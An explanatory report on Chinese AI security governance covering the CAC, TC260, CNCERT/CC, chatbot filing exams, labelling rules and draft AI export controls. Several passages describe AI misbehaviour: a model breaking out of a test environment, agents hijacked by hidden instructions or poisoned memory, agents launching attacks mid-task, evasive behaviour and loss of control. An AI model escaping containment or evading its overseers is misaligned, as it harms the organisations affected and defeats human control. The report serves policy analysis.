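# How China governs AI security risk: the Cyberspace Administration and the CPPCC's political advisers

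## Which Chinese bodies deal with AI security risk, and what do they mean by "security"?

In Chinese policy, AI security risk means the harm that artificial intelligence can do through its own faults, through attack or misuse, and through the content it produces. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, data and cybersecurity, writes binding rules for AI services and guides the technical bodies that publish the country's main catalogue of AI risks. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body under Communist Party leadership, sends ministries thousands of written recommendations a year, some about AI. Neither body passes laws, which is the role of the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). Several ministries are also responsible for parts of AI security.

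### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and faults (aviation safety) and "security" for attacks (airport security). Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out. The article responded to the British government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which the Center feared might narrow the institute's focus. A Chinese ministry could not signal the same change by replacing "safety" with "security" in a name, because anquan covers both.

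Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security", and the choice can change what a document seems to promise. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a long reform resolution containing the phrase 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish an AI anquan oversight system". Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* quotes an English version in which the Party undertakes to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took this as the clearest sign yet that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. With "security" instead, the phrase would look routine, especially because the first half of the same sentence is about cybersecurity, where the English version translates the same two characters as "security".

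Either translation is defensible, but the difference can mislead readers who compare documents. *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the State Council proposed an "AI security supervision and evaluation system" in its 2017 AI plan. Compared with the English text of 2024, this makes Beijing appear to have moved from security to safety in seven years, although the Chinese word stayed the same. Titles can also mislead about scope. *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019), from DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, has "security" in its title, but the Chinese text starts with subjects far from network defence, first Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and then Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

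Anquan also has a political sense, the security of Party rule, which neither English word suggests to most readers. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI anquan, translated in its English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, saw in it a strong similarity between Chinese and international thinking about catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this. It reports that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to a set of 2025 standards that list 31 main risks for developers to guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Singer and his critic may both be right about the pledge, since anquan covers both rogue systems and forbidden speech. The risks a document lists are therefore a better guide to what it means by anquan than the word itself.

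### How a content regulator came to lead on AI

The CAC began as a propaganda office. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to May 2011, when the State Council, the executive branch of government, set up a State Internet Information Office inside its information office. The parent office was the Party's External Propaganda Office under its government name. The new office's job was to clean up the internet, manage online news and content, and punish websites that broke the rules.

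In February 2014 Xi Jinping chaired the first meeting of a new Party group on cybersecurity, and the internet office merged with that group's general office. That August the State Council gave the reorganised body authority over online content. Its Chinese name stayed the same, but its English name became the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that it was not immediately as effective as Xi may have intended. In March 2018 the Party turned the group into a permanent Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. This was one of several such upgrades, which brought more resources and more power within the bureaucracy, according to DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*.

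Since then the CAC has also formally been the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, an arrangement that Chinese officials describe as "one institution with two nameplates". The banner on the CAC's website alternates between the Party's hammer and sickle and the State Council's logo. A 2018 State Council notice places the institution directly under the Party's Central Committee, outside the State Council system. China Media Project instead puts it under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, but DigiChina's reading of the 2018 notice is better documented. The CAC and the propaganda department are still linked through personnel. In 2022 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy director of the department, and the CAC listed that post first.

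The CAC, though not an obvious home for AI policy, came to it through its power over online content. Rogier Creemers, a specialist on Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, explained in an interview for Kuo (2023), *In a League of Its Own*, that the CAC took this power to include the recommendation of content by AI and, later, its generation. Both affect what people read, so they fell within the CAC's existing remit. The Party leadership takes a similar view, and its 2024 resolution covers generative AI in the section on cyberspace and public opinion.

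Legislation expanded the CAC's authority. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 treated undesirable content as a cybersecurity risk, Creemers said, and put the CAC in charge of coordinating cybersecurity work across government. Two 2021 laws, on data security and personal information, added authority over the data developers use to build models. As secretariat to the Commission, the CAC also has direct access to the top leadership, which ordinary ministries lack.

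Still, DigiChina judged in 2022 that the CAC's direct power to make rules was unclear outside online content and cross-border data. If so, treating generative AI as a kind of content kept the CAC where its legal authority was clearest, which may be partly why it did so. Carnegie's Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI regulations, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns.

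### The two technical bodies

Two specialist organisations do much of the CAC's technical work on AI. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team, dates from 2002 and has branches in every province. It monitors threats, issues alerts and coordinates responses to incidents. The industry ministry ran it until the 2018 reorganisation moved it to the Commission's office, the CAC.

TC260 writes cybersecurity standards. Its full English name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China, so it formally belongs to the standards authority. But Creemers told Kuo that the CAC has direct authority over it, and Sheehan and Singer describe both TC260 and CNCERT/CC as organisations under the CAC. Older documents and some newer translations call TC260 the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee.

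The division of labour between these bodies shifts between editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. CNCERT/CC organised the drafting of the 2025 edition and TC260 issued it as one of its technical documents, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two other organisations among the drafters of the 2026 edition, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC. The list is open-ended, so CNCERT/CC may have taken part as well. The CAC guided the work on both editions.

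Journalists rarely distinguish between the CAC, CNCERT/CC and TC260. When CNCERT/CC warned in March 2026 about OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a user's computer, *Chinese cybersecurity agency warns of risks in OpenClaw AI agent software* (Zhang, 2026) attributed the notice to the "national cybersecurity authority". CNCERT/CC was also the source for *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026), which has "China" in the headline and "China's cybersecurity watchdog" in the photo caption. In Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, the "top cyberspace regulator" is the CAC. "National cybersecurity agency" could also fairly describe TC260, whose Chinese name contains the words "national" and "cybersecurity".

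Only the CAC can follow a warning with an order. In the June 2026 advisory covered in Global Times' *China’s CNCERT issues security alert on AI agent skills*, CNCERT/CC urged companies to keep a list of approved add-ons for their agents and advised individuals to avoid any that promised "jailbreaking". The advice was good, but no one was legally required to follow it.

### The ministries around them

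The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and secret police service. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that its minister, Chen Yixin, set out his own list of AI threats in the CAC's journal. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and shares standards policy with the CAC, which is listed under its Party name as a co-author of MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, including the cyber police. Creemers recalled years of turf conflict between it and the CAC over data protection, during which few regulations emerged. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research programmes and research ethics, and the Ministry of Commerce handles trade and export controls. The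 National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and steers industrial policy.

Security is only part of what the government asks of these ministries. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* calls for faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry between 2025 and 2035.

### Advisers and legislators

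The CPPCC and the NPC hold their annual sessions in Beijing each March, together known as the Two Sessions, and foreign coverage often confuses the two bodies. The NPC is the legislature, and it passes and amends laws along with its Standing Committee, which meets throughout the year. For example, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) reports the Standing Committee's plan to amend that law with AI in mind.

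The CPPCC has no such power. It brings together more than 2,000 members from political parties, official mass organisations and various professions, along with people of no party, and it works under the Party's leadership, as described in Xinhua's *China's top political advisory body starts annual session* (2026). Its members submitted 5,992 proposals (ti'an, 提案) in the year to March 2026. A proposal goes to a ministry or another responsible body for a reply, whereas an NPC deputy with enough co-signatories can table a motion (yi'an, 议案) that may enter the legislative process. So if a newspaper reports that a delegate at the Two Sessions has called for an AI law, it is worth checking whether the delegate belongs to the CPPCC or the NPC.

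The two systems are linked at the top by Wang Huning, who chairs the CPPCC's National Committee and was a vice chair of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in 2018. This shows how small the leadership is, but it is not evidence that advice passes from one body to the other.

### Which documents bind

Chinese AI policy comes in documents of very unequal force, and their titles do not always give this away. The main types, with the most authoritative legislation first and technical documents after it, are these:

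| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; everything below must conform to it | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding | Regulations on network data security |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and, in practice, the CAC | Binding within the issuer's remit | CAC-led measures on generative AI |
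| Regulatory document (opinion, notice) | State Council, ministries, the CAC | Directs officials; not legally enforceable against companies | "AI+" opinions |
| Mandatory standard (code GB) | National standards authorities; TC260 drafts those on cybersecurity | Binding | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (code GB/T) | As above | Voluntary, unless a rule or regulator relies on it | Security requirements for generative AI services |
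| Framework | TC260 | None | AI Safety Governance Framework |

The legal status of the CAC's rules is open to question. Departmental rules are by definition issued by State Council agencies, and the CAC has formally stood outside the State Council since 2018. DigiChina noted that the personal information law refers to "CAC provisions" where legislators would normally have written "departmental rules", and asked whether the CAC's rules might belong to a different legal category. The CAC publishes them as departmental rules, so the question probably matters more to legal scholars than to companies launching chatbots.

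The standards and frameworks in the lower rows can also carry more force than they appear to. A recommended standard is voluntary in principle, but developers have to file a public chatbot with the CAC before launch, and China Media Project explains that the model has to meet the CAC's standards to complete that step. TC260 published its first risk framework in September 2024 and had a draft plan for the matching technical standards ready four months later. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

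The NPC, the State Council, the ministries and the CAC can therefore issue binding rules, each within its own limits. TC260 and CNCERT/CC make recommendations, which gain force when a regulator adopts them or tests against them. The CPPCC can only advise, but a ministry that receives an accepted CPPCC proposal must answer it, whereas a company can ignore a CNCERT/CC warning.

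## What can the CAC require of AI developers, and where do its powers stop?

A Hangzhou company that has trained its own language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot to the public in mainland China must make two filings with the CAC and complete a security assessment with numerical pass marks. Once the chatbot is running, the company must label what it produces and report serious failures within hours. Most of these duties don't apply if the company only lets its own engineers use the model. If it wants to publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a copy, it has to deal with the Ministry of Commerce.

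### Two filings and an exam

The older filing, which covers algorithms, is required by provisions on recommendation algorithms that the CAC and three other agencies brought into force in March 2022. They apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public. The company must register the algorithm's type and purpose and submit a self-assessment report within ten working days of launch. Separate provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extended the duty to services that generate or alter text, images, sound and video.

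The second filing comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, effective that August. The measures require providers to use lawfully sourced training data, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information. They also make providers responsible for a chatbot's output as if they had produced it themselves. Article 17 requires a security assessment for the same broad class of services.

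In practice, the Hangzhou company submits its documents to the provincial cyberspace office before launch. They include the self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its data annotators follow, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. The provincial office tests the model and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing. A company whose chatbot uses another company's filed model over an online connection needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered ones.

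The pass marks are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025. The standard is recommended, but in practice a company has to meet it to complete the filing.

| What the company tests | How much it samples | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A sample before collection and another after | No more than 5% illegal or harmful material |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
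| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |
| The chatbot's answers | At least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | A sample from a dedicated bank | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | A sample from a dedicated bank | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot can therefore pass with one bad answer in ten, though the questions are chosen to provoke bad answers. The requirement in the last row prevents a developer from reaching a perfect safety score by training the model to decline anything that touches on politics. The standard's bank of questions the model should answer includes some on Chinese history, culture and the political system.

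"Acceptable" here means free of the standard's 31 risks, nearly all of which concern what a chatbot might say. The standard groups them into five categories: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in demanding uses such as medicine.

### Labels and incident reports

Since September 2025 the company has also had to label what its chatbot generates. The labelling measures, which the CAC issued with three other agencies, distinguish two kinds of label. Users can see or hear an explicit label, such as a line of text stating that AI generated the content. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and records the provider and a reference number. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets detailed requirements, for example that the lettering on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter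 side. Platforms that host the content have to check the metadata and warn viewers when it indicates that AI was used. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then specify the user's responsibilities and keep a log for at least six months.

If something goes wrong, two separate reporting duties may apply, one of which concerns content. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that finds illegal material must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law through the service, keep records, and report to the authorities.

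The other duty covers damage to systems and data. Under the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, an ordinary network operator has four hours to notify the provincial cyberspace office of an incident that is "relatively major" or worse. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A leak of more than a million people's personal information or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan counts as relatively major. The operator must send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

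These thresholds depend on the harm done, whatever caused it. If an attacker hijacked the Hangzhou company's chatbot and it leaked two million users' records, the company would have four hours to report the incident. The incident measures would not require the company to tell anyone if a tester found that the model had tried and failed to get round its restrictions.

### If the chatbot is a companion

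Further rules apply to chatbots that have a personality and that users talk to for company. The CAC's interim measures on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft published in December 2025 aimed to stop people from becoming dependent on a simulated friend. It proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave the conversation, a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship, and a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide. Under the draft, a service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would have needed its own security assessment.

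The draft still mostly covers exchanges between a chatbot and its user, but it goes further than the filing rules by also regulating the relationship between them. A lawful answer can do harm as part of a three-month conversation, and only a rule about the relationship can address that.

### What happens to companies that break the rules

Penalties under the AI rules themselves are light. The 2023 measures mostly refer regulators to other laws, especially the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty for a violation, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

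The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, affects AI developers more through its penalties than through its much-noticed article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security oversight. It creates no new duties for developers, though it gives regulators a firmer legal basis for later rules. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for failing to deal with prohibited content, which chatbot providers can incur, from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases.

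Enforcement so far has looked more like content moderation than safety inspection. In 2024 the cyberspace office of Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, found that an AI writing site called Kaishanhou had generated prohibited material. It gave the company a warning and suspended the writing function for 15 days. A national campaign against misuse of AI began in April 2025. In June the CAC announced that the first phase had led to action against 3,700 accounts and more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and to the removal of about 960,000 pieces of content. Press reports have also named two ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, as enforcement targets, but both cases should be treated as unconfirmed until they are matched to a CAC notice.

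### Models that never meet the public

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. So the Hangzhou company could train a far more capable model, give it to 5,000 employees and let it write code on internal servers without a filing or a security assessment. Most of the labelling rules would not apply either.

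Some duties would remain. The laws on data and personal information apply to training whether or not a product follows. The incident measures apply to any network operator, so an internal agent that wrecked the company's systems could still trigger the four-hour report. Ethics rules led by the science ministry require a company to submit certain research to an ethics committee and then to a second panel of experts. This research includes highly autonomous decision systems in situations that threaten safety or health. The review, which the CAC does not run, is probably the nearest thing in Chinese law to a check before deployment on how a system might behave.

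The CAC's power over dangerous capabilities is harder to define. The Cybersecurity Law has long forbidden anyone to supply programs made for breaking into networks. That would cover a company selling an AI hacking tool, but may not cover a general-purpose model that happens to be very good at finding software flaws. None of the exam's 31 risks covers a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, help build a biological weapon or evade its operators. A model could refuse 95% of the forbidden questions, answer the rest inoffensively and still be very good at breaking into networks. TC260's framework does discuss such risks, but it is voluntary.

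### The commerce ministry's list

The binding text that comes closest to regulating capability covers exports. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need an export licence.

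The ministries have adjusted the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that they added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) shows that the July 2025 revision added battery manufacturing.

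Several of the proposed bans cover technology for cyberattacks. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and altering it to escape detection, if it meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. High-performance agents for use in those settings would also be banned. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do, would require a licence.

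The draft would also restrict exports according to a model's training data. It would ban the export of models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data laws. Exporters would need a licence for models trained on the next class down, "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that handing over the weights would be enough to trigger these rules, even if the data itself stayed in China. Important data would not count if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training set, it had not substantially improved core research capability in its field, and the model did not reproduce it.

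A separate entry, the one with most at stake for the big developers, covers the core technology of large models. It would apply to the weights, and also to key checkpoints (saved copies from during training), source code, architecture and methods for faster training or operation. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a model falls under this entry if it crosses any one of three thresholds:

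- 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training;
- 2 trillion parameters;
- "global leading capability", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

According to ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which give the two closer readings of the annex, size alone is enough under the second and third thresholds. The Straits Times describes those thresholds as if a model also had to meet the test for important data.

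Chinese training runs are still well below the compute threshold. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. Four Chinese models had already crossed the parameter threshold by 20 October: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

A model can be huge by one measure and modest by the other because of a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on any given piece of text. The name of the last Qwen model indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in all, with 95 billion active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one):

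compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba would have to train a model with 95 billion active parameters on roughly 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Training it on a more ordinary 30 trillion tokens would take only about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A compute limit alone would therefore not cover the models that Chinese companies build, because they are short of chips. The parameter limit does cover them, although ChinaTalk notes that a developer could design a model to stay just under 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba may not want to do that, since it said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

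The top-ten test is much vaguer. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and the volume of calls a model handles worldwide. It does not specify whose ranking counts, and rankings differ. ChinaTalk reads it as covering a model that makes the top ten on any single dimension. A cheap, popular model of middling ability could qualify on call volume alone.

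That breadth suggests the commerce ministry's account of its motives is incomplete. In its answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry stresses misuse by "non-state actors" and the need to keep AI under human control. These concerns fit the entries on malicious code much better than they fit a popularity ranking. The ministry also promises to take technologies off the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which makes more sense for trade secrets than for weapons. ChinaTalk divides the entries into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect the state, and puts frontier models in the first group. It adds that Xi Jinping has described intellectual property as a matter of national security, so officials may see no conflict between the two.

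The comment period closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue entries as a draft and warned companies not to treat either the bans or the promised exemptions as law.

### Why online access is not an export

Suppose the Hangzhou company's model is over the 2-trillion line and a bank in Singapore wants to use it. The draft treats the arrangement as an export of the model's technology if the company installs the model on the bank's own machines, but not if the bank's staff send questions to servers in Hangzhou.

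| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through an API (a connection for other software), an app or a website | Not an export of the model's technology |
| A lightweight version running on the user's device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
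| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Open release of the weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |

The ministry's test, according to its answers reprinted by IT之家, is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Online access doesn't move it, because the bank receives only the model's answers. The weights stay on the company's servers, where the company can watch for abuse, correct faults or cut off a customer. Once the bank has the weights, it can run the model unobserved and train away its refusals, and the company can't take the copy back. The bank can also study how the model works, which matters if the aim is to protect trade secrets. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds the same division in the biomedical entries, which treat selling ownership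 of a drug-making platform more strictly than selling services that use it.

The division is an imperfect security measure because an attacker can get help from a chatbot over the internet without holding its weights. The ministry's exemption for online services refers to models in the restricted class, so it may not extend to the banned technologies. But a general model with strong hacking skills could well be restricted rather than banned, or not listed at all.

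Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, including criminals, would qualify for an automatic licence, while selling them to one bank in Singapore would need an ordinary one. The ministry describes the automatic procedure as close to "report and export at once", and technology already in the public domain would be exempt from the controls. If preventing misuse were the only aim, open release would face the stricter licence. The arrangement looks more sensible as industrial policy, since open release is how Chinese developers have won users abroad, and the ministry says it wants to support open-source AI. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive for companies to rush out large open models before the rule becomes final.

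### The duty already in force

The list is still a draft, but a registration requirement in the announcement took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register on the commerce ministry's online platform. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the main details exporters must supply: who is sending and receiving the technology, the destination, the intended use and the expected value.

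The duty applies to a transfer of ownership abroad, a licence for use abroad, a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands, and anything else the ministry later specifies. ChinaTalk connects the foreign-control trigger with Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore and that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review led by the NDRC. A similar sale would now have to be registered first, and might also need an export licence under the final catalogue.

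The exporter has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. That is hard when the test is a place in the top ten and no ranking is named. In November, Akin's lawyers thought it was still unsettled which activities companies must register.

There is some evidence that open releases count as exports. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing a model or sharing code within a corporate group. On 22 October a social media account of the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The six days from announcement to release suggest that registration was no great obstacle for two well-known companies, though the state broadcaster had every reason to show the system running smoothly.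 ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called the outcome an "approval", but Jincheng Tongda & Neal more carefully describe registration as a way to gather information and guard against risk, distinct from a licensing system.

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

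### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot changed

A month after the announcement, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that leading Chinese developers were releasing models with weaker offensive cyber skills and better defensive ones. Tencent had cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot AI had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's recent models also had weaker offensive abilities, and the company had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights, so users could no longer download the full version and adapt it.

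Ding and Anderson present these changes as following the proposed export ban, and they did come after it. A causal link is also plausible, because a developer that removes a model's ability to write malicious code has less reason to fear the banned list, and one that keeps its weights in China can sell online access abroad without a licence. But no company in the report says it acted because of the draft.

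Developers also had reasons to hold back their models with or without an export rule. In October researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not attack other companies' websites. American developers were already restricting their most capable cyber models. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models were reaching a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". Z.AI had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared.

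The commerce ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the announcement, which is another reason timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Alibaba or Tencent could have known what was coming well before 16 October, which would explain how they had altered models ready so soon afterwards. A change made in September might also have been a response to the draft, and one made in November might have been planned all along.

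Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights fits the export explanation least well, because the draft would give open releases an automatic licence. Alibaba may have doubted that its best model would get the licence automatically in practice, or it may just as well have wanted customers to pay for access. The cuts at Tencent and Moonshot fit better, because they concern the capability the draft would ban. On current evidence, the draft probably strengthened a change that was already under way, and a company's own account would be needed to show that it did more.

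It is also uncertain how much the companies removed, because Ding and Anderson give no test scores from before and after. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from the training data balanced cost and effect well, but that no existing method could eliminate the risk. No CAC filing requires Tencent or Moonshot to measure what is left.

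## How do the cybersecurity bodies classify AI risk?

The CAC's filing exam does not cover hacking skills, weapons knowledge or agents that ignore instructions. The main text on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has reissued every September since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, sorts risks by origin: faults in the technology, the ways people use it, and its wider effects on society. The framework is voluntary, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark and says regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products.

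### Faults, uses and consequences

TC260 defines inherent risks as technical defects or weaknesses in models, algorithms and data, and in the computing facilities and software they run on. It treats some of these defects as unavoidable. The list has 17 entries, starting with hallucination, which TC260 attributes to the method itself, because statistical judgements about a complicated world based on limited data can never be completely reliable. Other entries cover tampering by attackers, who can poison the training data or, once the model is in use, corrupt the web pages it consults or an agent's stored memory. An entry added since version 1.0 covers synthetic data, which developers generate artificially for training. If they mix it in without filtering, rare cases drop out, errors build up, and the new model can end up worse than the old one.

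The general definition of application risks covers mistaken, excessive or malicious use of AI, but in practice the class also includes failures of agents and robots that nobody was misusing. For example, a company might allow an agent to read its email and pay its suppliers. Someone could steal the agent's credentials, or the company could have given it more access than it needs. The agent could misread an instruction or pursue a goal that an attacker had hidden in a message. It could call a payment tool that someone had altered, or store a false account number in its memory and use it for months. The framework has an entry for each of these problems, under identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory.

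Robots, which Chinese documents call "embodied intelligence", also have four entries. Glare or a deliberately misleading signal can fool a robot's sensors. A hallucination that would be a nuisance in a chatbot can cause a robot to injure someone in a factory or an operating theatre. People may grow attached to a care robot, or it may be unclear who is responsible after an accident. Where many machines work together, as in an automated warehouse or a drone swarm, one faulty unit can set off a chain of failures.

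The application class also includes the effect of AI on cybersecurity. Attackers can now carry out complex operations without much skill by giving AI orders in ordinary language. Defenders who rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks fall behind. The document adds that uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security capability in cyberspace, presumably between countries, though it names none.

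The 2026 text still lists older concerns about content. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis of the text, finds entries on illegal information that threatens ideological security, on "cognitive warfare" (the use of AI to manipulate what a population believes), and on "information cocoons" (the isolation that results when an algorithm keeps showing people what they already like).

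Derivative risks are the effects of AI on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control. The entries reported by OhmyNews that best fit this definition are damage to cultural diversity, a widening gap between those who have AI and those who don't, and the limits that carbon neutrality sets. The official English version calls these risks "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. So a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was using the framework's terms when he referred to "inherent and secondary risks" the day after the release, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports.

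The classes overlap. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company's server, that is an inherent risk, because the model departed from the behaviour its developer expected. It is also an application risk, because TC260 lists agents that launch attacks while pursuing a legitimate task. If nobody could stop the agent, it would be a derivative risk as well. The overlap is untidy but useful, because the framework has separate countermeasures for each class. The developer that trained the model, the company that gave it network access and the government can each respond differently to the same event.

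### What the 2025 and 2026 versions added

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already included the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, AI that becomes uncontrollable, and foreign export restrictions. Version 2.0 explained these risks at greater length and moved loss of control higher up. It nevertheless has a reputation for bringing extreme risks into Chinese policy. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who saw this as one of the version's most important changes and gave weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples.

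| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI lowers the skill needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | 2.0 discusses how models can pass on such knowledge |
| AI beyond human control | The last entry, worded as a future ethical risk | 2.0 puts human control first in a new appendix; 3.0 lists evasive behaviour as a present fault of models |
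| Open models | Flaws pass to any model built on a faulty one | 2.0 adds criminals who train malicious models; 3.0 compares the weaknesses of open and closed models |
| Work | AI changes "traditional views on employment" | 2.0 expects much lower demand for traditional labour |
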